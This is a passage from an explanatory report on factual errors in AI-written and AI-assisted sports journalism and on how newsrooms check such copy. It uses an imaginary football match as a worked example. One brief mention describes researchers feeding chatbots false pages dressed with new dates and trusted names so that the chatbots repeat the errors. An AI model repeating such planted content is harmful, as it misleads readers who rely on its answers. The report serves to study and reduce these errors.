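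In other cases, the error could come from either the retrieved page or the model's training. ChatGPT told Germany's Deutsche Welle that Olaf Scholz was chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg was head of NATO after both had left office, and Gemini told Belgium's VRT that a former justice minister still held the post. A model's stated knowledge cutoff doesn't show which cause is responsible, because its effective cutoff for a subject may be earlier. To find out, someone would have to ask the same model the same question with and without the page, as Hu and colleagues did with their sets of pages.

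Simple instructions can't resolve these conflicts. A model that always follows the page it finds will copy the old profile of Tanner, but searching is useless if the model always relies on what it learned in training.

### Errors in answers based on supplied documents

A reporter can avoid the search stages by uploading documents and asking a model to work only from those. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested this with 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. Half were news articles, and nearly all the rest were legal documents. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM five questions, ranging from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a precise one about particular court cases. They repeated the questions with 10, 100 and 300 documents where the tool allowed it.

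Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The models mostly got names and numbers right. Their usual error was claiming more than the documents supported, such as stating that an article was "written for a general audience" when nothing in it indicated this. They also dropped attributions, so a senator's opinion about TikTok at a hearing was stated as fact.

The same thing could easily happen in a match report. Suppose Holm tells reporters after a defeat, "I thought it was a clear penalty." A model given the transcript might write, "The referee denied Eastmere a clear penalty." Every name is right, and the incident took place, but the sentence states the manager's opinion as fact, so the newspaper is now accusing the referee of a mistake. Checking the names against a squad list would not catch this error.

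Other errors were less subtle. Several hallucinations included made-up quotations. ChatGPT also presented a possible TikTok ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea that appeared nowhere in the document it cited.

NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers, did best, with hallucinations in 2 of 15 answers (13%). The other two tools each had a rate of 40%. The researchers sensibly recommend that newsrooms choose tools that enforce attribution, but the experiment is too small to show that citations caused the difference. If the tools were equally reliable, a gap at least this wide between NotebookLM and the other two combined would appear by chance about 15% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

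The paper is also inconsistent about how many answers each tool gave. The methods section lists 10 from ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100 documents, and 15 from each of the others. The results section lists 10 from Gemini and 15 from ChatGPT. The methods section is probably right, because its numbers fit ChatGPT's document limit and imply 36 hallucinations in total, which matches the paper's statement that five hallucinations were 14% of the total. The rate for both tools is 40% in either version.

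A single researcher annotated all the answers, and whether a phrase overstates its source is often a matter of judgement, so a second reader might have counted more or fewer hallucinations. The documents also covered only one subject, a legal dispute, which offers far more opportunities to confuse opinion with fact than a team sheet does. Hagar and colleagues describe the results as directional. The results still show that supplying the right documents doesn't guarantee a faithful answer.

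### A published error becomes a source

Search can also feed AI-written text back into chatbots. In the European study, Gemini cited a shared Gemini chat for a statement about Greenland. The EBU toolkit lists another answer in which Gemini cited a promotional site that publishes AI-generated news posts. Both sources look unsuitable to anyone who opens them.

On December 8, 2025, a well-known Canadian sports outlet, which Quadrelli doesn't name, wrongly wrote that Logan Cooley had won the 2023–24 Art Ross Trophy, which goes to the player with the most points in the National Hockey League's regular season. Cooley had 44 points, and the winner had 144. For much of that day, chatbots told people who asked that Cooley had won, using the article as their source.

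The correct winner was surely in the models' training data, since the season had ended more than a year earlier and thousands of pages named him. The chatbots seem to have given one recent page from a trusted site more weight than everything older. Hu and colleagues exploited the same weakness by putting new dates and trusted names on pages with wrong information. A reporter who used a chatbot to check the article would have seen the article's mistake confirmed.

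Quadrelli believes that AI wrote the false claim, because no human who covers hockey would invent it. The inference is reasonable, but the outlet hasn't confirmed it. By the end of the day, the chatbots' answers attributed the claim to an error in an "AI-generated news article". Those answers could have been based on online complaints about the article, so they aren't independent evidence.

Those complaints probably also explain why the answers improved so quickly. Hockey fans know who wins the Art Ross, and they reacted within hours. If a local site gave the wrong contract length for Eastmere's left-back, probably nobody would publish a correction that a chatbot could find.

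## Match reports generated from game data

Instead of searching the web for the facts of a match, a sports desk can pay a supplier for a feed of game data, delivered during or soon after play. Software then selects the facts worth reporting and puts them into words, using a template or a language model. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) calls these two tasks "what to say" and "how to say it". The software can make mistakes in either task even when every value in the feed is right.

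### From feed to sentence

Suppose that the imaginary clubs Eastmere and Norhaven meet on a Saturday in December, and the feed contains this:

| | Eastmere | Norhaven |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 2 | 1 |
| Scorers | Marta Solberg 23, Ines Okoro 81 | Lea Dahl 58 |
| Goalkeeper | Nora Vik | Petra Lind |
| Substitutions | Ada Brandt for Solberg 64 | None |

A program first classifies the match. For example, it might label a match as having a late winner if a team wins by one goal and scores the last goal after the 75th minute. The program then picks a template for that type of match, such as "{winner} beat {loser} {score} on {day} thanks to a goal from {scorer} in the {minute} minute", and fills in the gaps. The result is "Eastmere beat Norhaven 2-1 on Saturday thanks to a goal from Ines Okoro in the 81st minute."

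The template takes each player's club from the feed, which lists Lind with Norhaven, the club she joined in July. It holds no data from last season, so it can't name her as goalkeeper for Eastmere, her former club.

But an editor might want several sentences that this feed can't support.

| Sentence | What it would need |
|---|---|
| "Lind was facing her former club" | A record of transfers |
| "The win took Eastmere up to second" | The league table after the day's other matches |
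| "Solberg limped off" | An injury report, or somebody who saw it |
| "Okoro's header looped over Lind" | A description or video of the goal |
| "Holm praised her team's patience" | An interview with the manager |

A more detailed feed could supply the first two and perhaps the third. A template leaves out whatever the feed lacks, while a language model given the same feed might add all five.

### Lede AI and Gannett

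Richland Source, a local news organisation in Ohio, has a staff of ten and one full-time sports reporter, and its region has more than 20 high schools. To cover the games its reporters couldn't attend, it began building and using software called Lede AI. Co-founder Jay Allred explained how the software works in On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*.

Lede AI took results from ScoreStream, a service that collects scores, often from fans. It sorted each game into a scenario, such as a close game, a blowout or a fourth-quarter comeback, and filled in a template for that scenario. The software didn't use a language model. Allred said that a person had written every word in its library and that two others had checked it.

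In August 2023 Gannett, the largest newspaper company in the United States, started using Lede AI in six or seven markets. Readers soon began posting its stories online. GBH (2023), a Boston public broadcaster, quoted one from the Columbus Dispatch that had WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT and LOSING_TEAM_MASCOT where the teams' nicknames belonged. Allred confirmed that a couple of opening sentences had run with a variable in place of a mascot, and blamed bugs in code that his company had written specially for Gannett.

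The awkward phrasing had a different cause. A person had written "close encounters of the athletic kind", the phrase readers mocked, and it had been in the library for years. The interviewer, Micah Loewinger, found it or something similar in more than 140 Richland Source articles from 2023 alone.

Engadget quoted a two-sentence story about the Hardin County Tigers' 48-12 win over the Memphis Business Execs in Tennessee. Both sentences gave the teams, the score and the sport, which fits another bug Allred described, where the software printed two versions of the same opening. The second sentence added only that Hardin County "scored early and often", but a final score doesn't show when a team scored. Some ScoreStream results probably included scores by quarter, since Lede AI could recognise a fourth-quarter comeback. If the result for this game didn't, the template added a detail that the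 data didn't support, without any language model being involved.

Gannett paused the project and reportedly rechecked and updated every story. The corrected Tennessee story contained only the first sentence. Futurism noticed that some Gannett papers were still publishing similar pieces after the company announced the pause. On the Media later called the pause indefinite. None of these accounts gives an example of a wrong score. The criticism was mostly about the writing, and the worst mistakes were so obvious that any reader could catch them.

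Richland Source itself kept the software. Its statewide sports page still credits Lede AI for its high school briefs.

### What researchers learned from basketball summaries

Templates soon become repetitive, so researchers tried to train systems on reports written by people. Wiseman and colleagues released the RotoWire dataset for this purpose. It pairs about 4,900 professional summaries of NBA basketball games with the games' statistics, which average 628 records per game. Each record has a name, a type and a value, such as "Russell Westbrook, points, 50".

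Some of their models could copy a word directly from the data. In simplified form, the probability of the next word was

P(word) = P(copy) × P(word | copied) + P(write freely) × P(word | written freely)

Suppose a model writing match reports copies each name from the game data with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it copies all 12 names in a report is 0.95¹², or about 54%. In the other 46% of reports, at least one name comes from what the model learned in training, so it may be wrong even when the game data is correct.

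Copying helped, but a simple template system still did much better at choosing facts and stating them correctly. The neural models wrote more fluently.

The training text partly caused these additions. One RotoWire summary describes the Atlanta Hawks as "in desperate need of a win" against a "shorthanded" Miami team, but neither detail appears in the statistics. A model trained on thousands of such summaries, each paired with game statistics, learns to add details that aren't in the data. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) describes a revised dataset that leaves out content the statistics don't support.

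In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) counted the errors such systems made. They paid three basketball followers to mark every false statement in 21 stories from three neural systems. The checkers classified and corrected each error, and the researchers kept the majority view. The examples in the table come from a sample text the researchers assembled from several systems' output.

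| Type of error | Number found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | A half-time score of 59-42 that was really 46-52 |
| Name | 105 | Boston as the next opponent instead of Sacramento |
| Word | 80 | "Out-scored", for the team that was behind |
| Context | 19 | "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", straight after a sentence about a player on the other team |
| Not checkable | 6 | A player's scoring average at that point in the season |
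| Other, or no majority | 24 | |

That makes 418 errors, or about 20 per 289-word story. Thomson and Reiter say published sports stories should average less than one error each, and suggest 0.1 as a better target.

The context error is the hardest to catch by checking names. Thomas played in the game, but the word "added" implies that he played for the wrong team, so a checker who looked only for his name in the line-ups would miss the error.

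Thomson and Reiter counted only untrue statements as errors, rather than every statement the data didn't support. If a system without a fixture list guesses the next opponent correctly, their method records no error. They argue that this is closer to what users want, which is reasonable for judging a finished story. When choosing software, though, lucky guesses should count against a system, because its next guess may be wrong.

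*Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the Document-Level Generation and Translation Task* (Saleh, Bérard and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that won a competition to write game summaries from data. The system still invented injuries to Ricky Rubio (knee) and Karl-Anthony Towns (ankle), put a team last in its division and gave season averages, although the data contained no injuries, rankings or averages. It also made mistakes about facts that were in the data. In one game both teams had 21 assists, but the system credited the Oklahoma City Thunder with ten more than their opponents.

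Other additions were correct. The system named Oracle Arena as the venue of a Golden State Warriors home game, a detail that could only have come from its training text. The Warriors moved to a new arena in 2019, so the same addition would be wrong in a report on a home game played after the move.

When the researchers replaced a team's name in the data with a fictional one, the system almost always changed it back to a real team's name. They suspected they had trained it too long on too few games, since earlier versions handled unknown names better. The system could have made the same mistake with a club that had just changed its name.

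Saleh and colleagues thought that adding the missing facts to the data would prevent most of the invented details. That should work for injuries and rankings, which people record, but it wouldn't help with remarks that nobody made.

### Measurements on newer models

Language models have improved much since then, but the format of the data still matters. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) gave two open models from 2024 the play-by-play records of 30 NBA games in three formats. They marked 3,312 errors by hand in the 180 resulting summaries. The table shows errors per 100 words.

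| Format of the data | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| JSON, with a label for every value | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Table with one row per play | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Raw log in ordinary phrases | 7.1 | 6.0 |

Even with JSON, that is roughly ten errors per summary. Thomson and Reiter's stories had about seven errors per 100 words. But the newer task was harder, with more than 450 plays in a game, and the count included subjective phrases such as "pivotal moment".

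The raw log gave players' initials and surnames, such as "L. James", and the models had to supply the first names. In a game between the Cleveland Cavaliers and the Houston Rockets, Qwen named Christian Wood, who was on neither team, instead of Cam Whitmore. Wood had left Houston in 2022, so the model may have still associated him with the team. Both models also sometimes credited a star with a lesser-known player's actions, as when they attributed Dalton Knecht's baskets to LeBron James. Names are therefore reliable only if the feed gives them in full and the software copies them.

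Reports look more accurate when software checks them. In *Tree-of-Text*, Chiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini to write basketball reports from statistics. About 94% of the facts that software could extract from the reports matched the data, which leaves about three mismatches per report. The true number of errors is probably higher, because when Thomson and Reiter tested this kind of measure, it caught only 34% of wrong numbers and 39% of wrong names, and it can't detect context errors at all.

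Chiang and colleagues reduced the mismatches by having the model split the data into small tables, write a short text about each and merge the texts. In badminton, the share of facts that agreed with the data rose from 83% to 96%, though the test set had only nine matches. In basketball, it rose by one percentage point, and the reports contained fewer facts.

Shorter game records are easier to summarize accurately. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) had GPT-4.1 write ice hockey summaries from compact game records. A second model judged the summaries and found an average of 0.37 errors in each, counting both wrong facts and additions that couldn't be checked against the data. The figure is approximate because human annotators often disagreed about what counted as uncheckable.

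Training can reduce such additions. The researchers trained a large open model on about 40,000 pairs of encyclopedic facts and human-written text, then used its output to train a much smaller one. The small model's errors per hockey summary fell from 1.38 to 0.03, within Thomson and Reiter's target. Across all five subjects tested, its uncheckable additions fell from an average of 0.53 per text to 0.05. Its texts also covered more of the data than they had before training, so the drop didn't come from saying less.

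Current models also handle fictional names much better than the Naver system did. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models short sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. Some sets were true, some were false and some had made-up names. On a scale from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the data, the two largest models averaged 4.94 for true sets and 4.92 for the others.

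In one exception, the data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the historically correct year. The correction was right in this case, but a model that overrides a feed from memory could also list a transferred player at her old club. The sets contained at most nine facts, and faithfulness generally fell as the number rose, so a full match feed would be a harder test.

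The leading models of late 2026 are stronger than most of those in these studies and would probably make fewer errors, so the studies are more useful for showing where errors occur than for estimating how often they occur today.

### ESPN and the Associated Press

ESPN has published AI-written game recaps since September 2024. It began with the Premier Lacrosse League and the National Women's Soccer League, for which it previously had no recaps. ESPN said a human editor would review each recap. According to SGI Europe, the AI is Microsoft's, while ESPN, its parent company Disney and the consultancy Accenture control the training and prompts. ESPN has since added college baseball, college softball, and basketball's G League and Summer League.

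Within days, an ESPN recap missed the main story of a match. On September 8, 2024, Alex Morgan, one of the best-known American footballers, played the last match of her career, a 4-1 home defeat for the San Diego Wave against the North Carolina Courage. Awful Announcing described how she took off her boots at midfield and waved to the crowd in tears. The recap didn't mention her until ESPN added her at 8:59 a.m. Eastern the next day.

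ABC News' *Alex Morgan says goodbye in San Diego to crowd of 26,500* shows what a reporter had to work with. Morgan had announced three days earlier that she was pregnant and retiring. She wore the captain's armband and left the pitch after 13 minutes. (Awful Announcing gives 15 minutes, the sort of discrepancy that game data can settle.)

A normal data feed would include Morgan's place in the line-up and her early substitution. Software could flag a captain's departure after 13 minutes as unusual, but it couldn't explain the substitution without the retirement announcement. The recap might also have scored perfectly under Thomson and Reiter's method, which counts false statements but not omissions.

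ESPN's July 2026 headline on the Houston Rockets' win over the Denver Nuggets contained a different kind of error. According to Front Office Sports, it read "Rockets' Thornton sparks Nuggets to win". Both clubs and the player's team were correct, so checking the names would not have revealed that the headline credited the win to the wrong side. It stayed up from Saturday to Monday. ESPN first corrected it to "Thornton sparks Rockets in over Nuggets", then had to change it again to restore the missing "win".

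The dropped word looks like a typing slip, which fits ESPN's explanation that a human editor was at fault. A person or a model could have written the original headline, and ESPN's statement is the only evidence that it was a person. Either way, software could have checked the winner in the headline against the score in the feed.

Front Office Sports' *ESPN Defends AI Game Coverage Amid Backlash* pointed out that the Associated Press had been automating game stories for years before ESPN started. In 2016 the agency began covering minor-league baseball with template software from Automated Insights, an approach closer to Lede AI's than to ESPN's. The template can't invent an injury, but it also can't recognise a farewell unless somebody has written a rule for one.

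Some game data are published with almost no prose. News-Press NOW, a local American site, carries college basketball results under the byline of Sportradar, a data company. One player's entry reads "Daniels 1-7 3-3 6", meaning Daniels made one of seven shots from the field and all three free throws, for six points. An entry like this can't contain a wrong verb or put a player in the wrong context, but readers have to work out that the one basket was a three-pointer.

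### Errors that game data prevent and errors they leave

How much a data feed helps depends on what writes the report. The table assumes that the feed gives full names and that the template states only what is in the data.

| Error | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Former player in the line-up | Prevented | Rare, but possible |
| Wrong score or scorer | Prevented | Possible, especially with long records |
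| Invented injury or quotation | Prevented | Possible |
| Outdated background, such as an old stadium | Possible if the template includes it | Possible |
| Missing main story | Likely when the story is outside the feed | Likely, unless the model gets other sources |
| Fault in the feed | Repeated | Usually repeated |

The last row matters because a report can match its data and still be wrong if the data is wrong. Allred described Lede AI's copy as "accurate as long as the data is accurate". If a fan enters Eastmere's 2-1 win with the scores reversed, the template will produce a fluent report of a Norhaven victory.

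The paper that introduced RotoWire appears to contain an error in its sample data. Its table gives Miami 103 points and Atlanta 95, but the human-written summary beside it has Atlanta winning 103-95. The table also gives Atlanta a record of 7 wins and 15 losses, which the summary gives to Miami. Somebody probably swapped the two team labels. A model that followed this table would name the wrong winner, and a checker who compared its report with the table would approve it. Adding up the players' points for each team should reveal the swap.

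A feed can also be missing whole games. Richland Source's *Centerville Elks* page includes a playoff round-up by Lede AI, with a note that the round-up covers only games reported to the ScoreStream app. Without that note, readers who didn't see their school listed couldn't tell whether it had played.

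## How editors check AI-assisted copy and what they miss

Most publishers rely on a person to catch errors in a story, whether it starts from a data feed, a web search or a chatbot. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (August 2026) draws on interviews with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. Almost every newsroom involved still treated human oversight as its main safeguard for AI-generated content.

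CNTI (2026), a research centre for news and technology, found that newsroom AI policies commonly call for human verification of a model's output, but that few give concrete steps for it. An editor told to "verify" a match report still has to work out which claims to check, against which record and as of which date.

### What newsrooms' rules require

In 2023 the Associated Press told its journalists to treat any output from a generative AI tool as "unvetted source material". Under that rule, a reporter has to confirm anything a chatbot writes before using it, much as they would a tip from a stranger.

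The agency has since allowed more uses. In 2024 it began trials that included translating stories into Spanish. AP journalists wrote the original stories and edited the translations, according to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*. The July 2026 rules also allow AI for early research, transcription and document summaries, MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports. AI may not replace original reporting, source verification or fact-checking, and a journalist must review all output. The work involved in that review depends on the task. An editor can compare a Spanish translation with the English story, but a chatbot's answer to a research question has no original to check against, so the reporter has to find a source for it.

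The BBC told the EBU (2025) that its internal guidance was not to use generative AI directly to create news, current affairs or factual content, though it saw value in using it for summaries and reformatting. According to the trade publication IBC, the BBC also labels AI use where audiences might otherwise feel misled, for example in live text commentaries.

CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) describes how Bloomberg News and Reuters oversee AI use. Bloomberg News publishes nothing without human oversight and holds journalists responsible for every word. Reuters requires AI training every year, and a committee under its editor-in-chief meets monthly to test tools against the agency's standards. Reuters can also switch a tool off if something goes wrong. A committee like this decides which tools reporters may use, but it can't check the individual sentences written with them.

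The New York Times bans freelancers from submitting anything that generative AI has produced, modified or enhanced, or that they have entered into such a tool, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). ESPN promises that a human will review every AI recap, but it blamed a human for the headline that credited Houston's win to Denver.

Industry codes add little detail. The code applied by IPSO, a British press regulator, covers all published content, whatever tools the publisher used, according to Steigenberger in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*. In the United States, AI is the first reason the Society of Professional Journalists gives for revising its ethics code after 12 years. Publishers would follow the 967-word draft voluntarily, according to Noveck (2026) in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*.

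Together with the changes that publishers made after mistakes, these rules suggest five checks:

1. Treat everything a model writes as unverified, even when it has only shortened or translated a reporter's own story.
2. Trace each claim to a primary source, such as the league's match record rather than another site's report.
3. Hear or read the original of every quotation.
4. Find out who a new contributor is, and contact some of the people in the article.
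5. Edit bought-in material as carefully as staff copy.

### Rules and habits

A policy can't help if writers haven't read it. The Australian site Crikey bans AI, but it hadn't sent its guidelines to a contributor who used ChatGPT to proofread an article and suggest better phrasing. Crikey took down four of her articles in March 2026, after an AI professor complained on LinkedIn, Press Gazette reported. Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish publisher Zetland, told CJR that his company's AI policy is "not at all important" and that he doubts anyone looks at it. Zetland relies on its editorial culture instead.

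Newsrooms can have good checking habits without an AI policy. The Wisconsin State Journal fired a reporter whose story included a business, its owner and a quotation that AI had made up. Matthew DeFour of Wisconsin Watch, a different newsroom, said his organisation would have caught the error, though it was still writing its AI policy. He didn't say how, but a phone call to the business would probably be enough. A newsroom that always makes such calls is better protected than one that has an excellent policy but no time to follow it.

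### Checking one match paragraph

Suppose that Eastmere's 2-1 win over Norhaven, the imaginary match used earlier, took place on Saturday, December 5. A model might summarise it like this:

> Eastmere beat Norhaven 2-1 at home on Saturday to climb to second. Marta Solberg put Eastmere ahead after 23 minutes, and Lea Dahl levelled just before half-time. Ines Okoro, a summer signing from Norhaven, won it in the 81st minute with a shot past the former Eastmere goalkeeper Petra Lind. "The players showed real character," said Eastmere's manager, Ruth Tanner.

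These 61 words contain at least twelve claims.

| Claim | Record to consult | When it must hold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastmere won 2-1 | League's match record | Final whistle, December 5 | Correct |
| The match was at home on Saturday | League's match record | December 5 | Correct |
| Eastmere climbed to second | League table | After the day's last match | Wrong: third by the evening |
| Solberg scored in the 23rd minute | League's match record | During the match | Correct |
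| Dahl equalised just before half-time | League's match record | During the match | Wrong: 58th minute |
| Okoro scored the winner in the 81st minute | League's match record | During the match | Correct |
| Okoro's goal was a shot | Match video | 81st minute | Wrong: a header |
| Okoro joined from Norhaven in the summer | The clubs' transfer notices | Summer 2026 | Wrong: she was already at Eastmere |
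| Lind was in goal for Norhaven | League's match record, including substitutions | 81st minute | Correct |
| Lind used to play for Eastmere | Eastmere's squad page from last season | Before her move in July | Correct |
| Tanner is Eastmere's manager | Eastmere's notice of its latest appointment | December 5 | Wrong: Birgit Holm since October |
| The manager said these words | Recording of the post-match interview | After the match, December 5 | Wrong: nobody said them |

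A checker should open the match record first, because it settles half of these claims in a minute or two. The team sheet is less reliable, since clubs submit it before kick-off and a player can get hurt in the warm-up. A preview has no team sheet yet, so the checker has to use the official squad page on the day of publication and look up injuries and suspensions separately.

A date alone may not be precise enough for checking a league position. Eastmere was second at the final whistle, but another team overtook it that evening. The relevant date for the manager is the match date. If Eastmere dismissed Holm on Sunday, Monday's paper could still quote what she said on Saturday but would have to call her the former manager.

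The error about Okoro's transfer is probably the easiest to miss. Lind did move between these clubs last summer, but in the opposite direction. Someone who searches for "Eastmere Norhaven transfer" will find a genuine report and may take it as confirmation, so the search has to include Okoro's name.

The checker should also look for the quotation before correcting the manager's name, so that the story doesn't attribute the invented remark to Holm.

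After the checks, the paragraph might read:

> Eastmere beat Norhaven 2-1 at home on Saturday. Marta Solberg put them in front after 23 minutes, and Lea Dahl levelled in the 58th. Ines Okoro won it in the 81st minute with a header past the former Eastmere goalkeeper Petra Lind. "We stayed patient," said Eastmere's manager, Birgit Holm.

Checking each claim in a story won't reveal an omission, such as a red card the model left out. To find omissions, the checker has to start from the match record and look for anything missing from the story.

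### A quotation and a merged account

On April 14, 2026, the New York Times published an article in which AI had turned a summary of Pierre Poilievre's views into a quotation. The paper attributed the words to a March speech and also printed them on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. Checking the quotation against a recording or transcript of the speech would have exposed the error.

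Unpublished reported that a reader questioned the quotation on April 15 in a reply to the reporter's post on the social network Bluesky. The paper's editors apparently had not questioned it. The Times corrected the article on May 1 and replaced the quotation with genuine ones from a speech in April. In the editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the paper blamed the reporter for not verifying the tool's output. That criticism is fair, but the note doesn't explain why the correction took 16 days after a public warning.

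In May the Times emailed its freelancers about its AI ban, although its own Canada bureau chief, not a freelancer, had written the article. A spokesperson told CJR that the email had nothing to do with recent events. According to Pugliese's *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, the email's heading called it a periodic reminder of the paper's ethics policies.

At the Sacramento Bee, reporters did review the AI-written text. The paper's owner, McClatchy, uses a "Content Scaling Agent" to turn its journalists' stories into versions for different audiences. Company policy requires the original reporters to review each version. McClatchy tells its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts".

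In April 2026 the Bee used the tool for an article about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress, who has since resigned. CJR reports that one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women and that the reporters missed the error. When someone noticed, the Bee removed the line without publishing a correction, apparently in violation of McClatchy's policy.

McClatchy disputes this account. Greg Farmer, its executive vice president of local news, said the journalists had confirmed that the article was factual. He said an editor had the text changed because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Even by his account, the published sentence was unclear about who had said what. Readers couldn't have checked it, because only the reporters and their editors knew who the witnesses were. Since the Bee published no correction, people who read the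 first version have no reason to doubt it.

### A reading list and a fake freelancer

The Chicago Sun-Times published a 2025 summer reading list that included books that don't exist, and its editorial staff hadn't reviewed the list before it was printed. The supplier, King Features, had a strict policy against AI-generated content, but a freelancer used AI without telling the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer, which also ran the list, said the use of AI had broken its own rules. Neither policy was a substitute for looking up the titles in a library catalogue, which would have taken a few minutes.

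Press Gazette doesn't say who first noticed the fake books. The Sun-Times now requires licensed material to meet its editorial standards and carry a label identifying it as third-party content. The label shows readers where the material came from, but errors will remain unless somebody edits it.

A supplier's assurance can't replace editing either. In 2023, Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews under the names of people who didn't exist. The magazine's publisher said its supplier, AdVon, had assured it that humans wrote all the reviews, but two sources told Futurism that AI had generated some of the content. The publisher ended the partnership, and it is still unclear who was right. Either way, the magazine could have checked whether the authors existed by trying to phone them.

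The "Margaux Blanchard" articles of 2025 got past editors at several publications. Wired published one in May and removed it soon after. An unusual payment request from Blanchard had made the editors suspicious, and they concluded that the story was an AI fabrication. Stories by new contributors to Wired are supposed to get a proper fact-check and an edit by a senior editor, but this one got neither.

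Business Insider and others removed Blanchard's articles only in August, after Jacob Furedi, the editor of Dispatch, had received a suspicious pitch and alerted Press Gazette, whose reporters couldn't trace most of the people in her stories. In 2026, after an invoice raised doubts about a columnist at the Mississippi Free Press, its opinion editor found another editor who had already caught the same writer. Both cases suggest that editors could avoid some of these mistakes by warning each other sooner.

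Business Insider eventually removed 38 first-person essays because of doubts about who had written them or whether they were true. It found no such problem in its news articles. Personal essays are hard to check because often only the author can confirm what happened.

Contacting the people quoted in an article works well, but the editor has to find their contact details without relying on the writer. When the Toronto magazine The Grind questioned writers it suspected of using AI, some supplied fake phone numbers and addresses for their interviewees. Nicholas Hune-Brown of the Local directly contacted people quoted in earlier articles by a freelancer he suspected, and they denied having spoken to her.

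A publisher can withdraw an article without proving that AI was involved. In September 2026, the Canadian magazine Policy Options withdrew an article published under the name Daniel Robson because it couldn't resolve concerns about the contributor's identity (Policy Options, 2026).

### CNET's audit

To learn how many errors get past editors, a publisher has to recheck a whole set of stories rather than rely on individual cases. The technology site CNET did this in January 2023, after criticism of factual errors in one of the 77 short explainers on financial services it had produced with its own AI engine. Editors had generated the outlines, then expanded and edited the AI drafts before publication. CNET audited all 77 stories and corrected 41, or 53%.

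CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said that only a small number of the 53% needed substantial correction and that several others had minor problems, such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague wording. But a transposed number can matter a great deal in an article about money. CNET didn't report a similar audit of stories written without AI, so the result doesn't show how much worse the AI-assisted ones were.

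A much smaller audit would have revealed the problem earlier. If CNET had picked five of the 77 stories at random and checked them thoroughly, the chance of finding at least one that needed correction would have been

1 − (36/77 × 35/76 × 34/75 × 33/74 × 32/73) ≈ 0.98

The rarer the errors, the more stories a publisher has to check. If 5% of its stories need correction, it has to check 59 for a 95% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). It also has to check them against the original records, because a second reading of the text alone may miss the same errors as the first.

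Most errors in these cases were found by outsiders or by accident, partly because newsrooms have little reason to announce mistakes they catch before publication. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate what share of errors review prevents. An audit can at least measure what share of published stories still contain errors.

### Why reviewers miss errors

A model writes the false parts of a story as fluently as the true ones. A human writer who doesn't understand something may write a vague or awkward sentence, which alerts the editor. In the Eastmere paragraph, the sentence about Okoro's transfer reads just as well as the one about Solberg's goal.

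Reviewers also rarely get a list of what the model changed. A word processor can mark each edit a person makes, but when a model rewrites a whole story, the same feature marks nearly everything, so a sentence with a new meaning looks like those that were only reworded. The reporters at the Bee may have faced a further difficulty, because if the sentence combined two real accounts, they would have recognised each detail from their own reporting, and only the combination would have been new.

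The Indian news site Scroll is working on one remedy, a system that labels the parts of a story sentence by sentence and records where each came from. A reviewer could then see when half a sentence came from one witness and half from another.

Time is another problem. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under one byline on the business site Quartz on October 8, 2026, and estimated the reporter's daily output at about 20,000 words. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves about nine minutes per article, at an average length of 385 words. At the density of the Eastmere paragraph, an article of that length would contain about 76 claims, and the reporter would have about seven seconds to check each one, even if choosing the subject and producing the text took no time. Business stories may contain fewer claims per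 sentence, and someone without a byline may have helped, but one person couldn't trace every claim to a primary source at that speed.

Even a reviewer with enough time may trust a machine too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In CJR's *Can AI Tools Meet Journalistic Standards?*, AI safety researcher Sean McGregor compares it to riding in a self-driving car. He argues that once the system performs adequately, people lose the ability to pay attention and safeguard it.

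If McGregor is right, better models will reduce published errors by less than their gains in accuracy suggest. Suppose that 10% of a model's stories contain an error and an alert editor catches nine out of ten. One story in 100 is published with an error. If a newer model makes errors in only 1% of stories, but the editor has relaxed and catches only half of them, one story in 200 is published with an error. A tenfold drop in the model's error rate has only halved the newspaper's. These numbers are invented, but a newsroom could measure its editors' catch rate by adding known errors to test copy and counting how many they find.

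The Reuters Institute describes experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School on "cognitive surrender", their term for leaving judgement and responsibility to AI. In three studies with 1,372 participants, people adopted AI answers even when the researchers had deliberately made them wrong, and their confidence rose regardless. Nothing in the account indicates that the participants were journalists. Reporters should be more suspicious than most people and face real consequences for mistakes, but they also work to deadlines. The experiments make automation bias a plausible explanation for missed errors in newsrooms, but they don't show how common it is there.

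Journalists also report that careful checking wears them out. Sannuta Raghu, head of AI product at Scroll, said that staff go through AI-assisted copy with a "fine-tooth comb", even material they would otherwise publish comfortably. Scroll has therefore limited how much AI-assisted copy they review. Annika Ruoranen, former responsible-AI lead at the broadcaster Yle, found that oversight there fell to middle managers who were already very busy.

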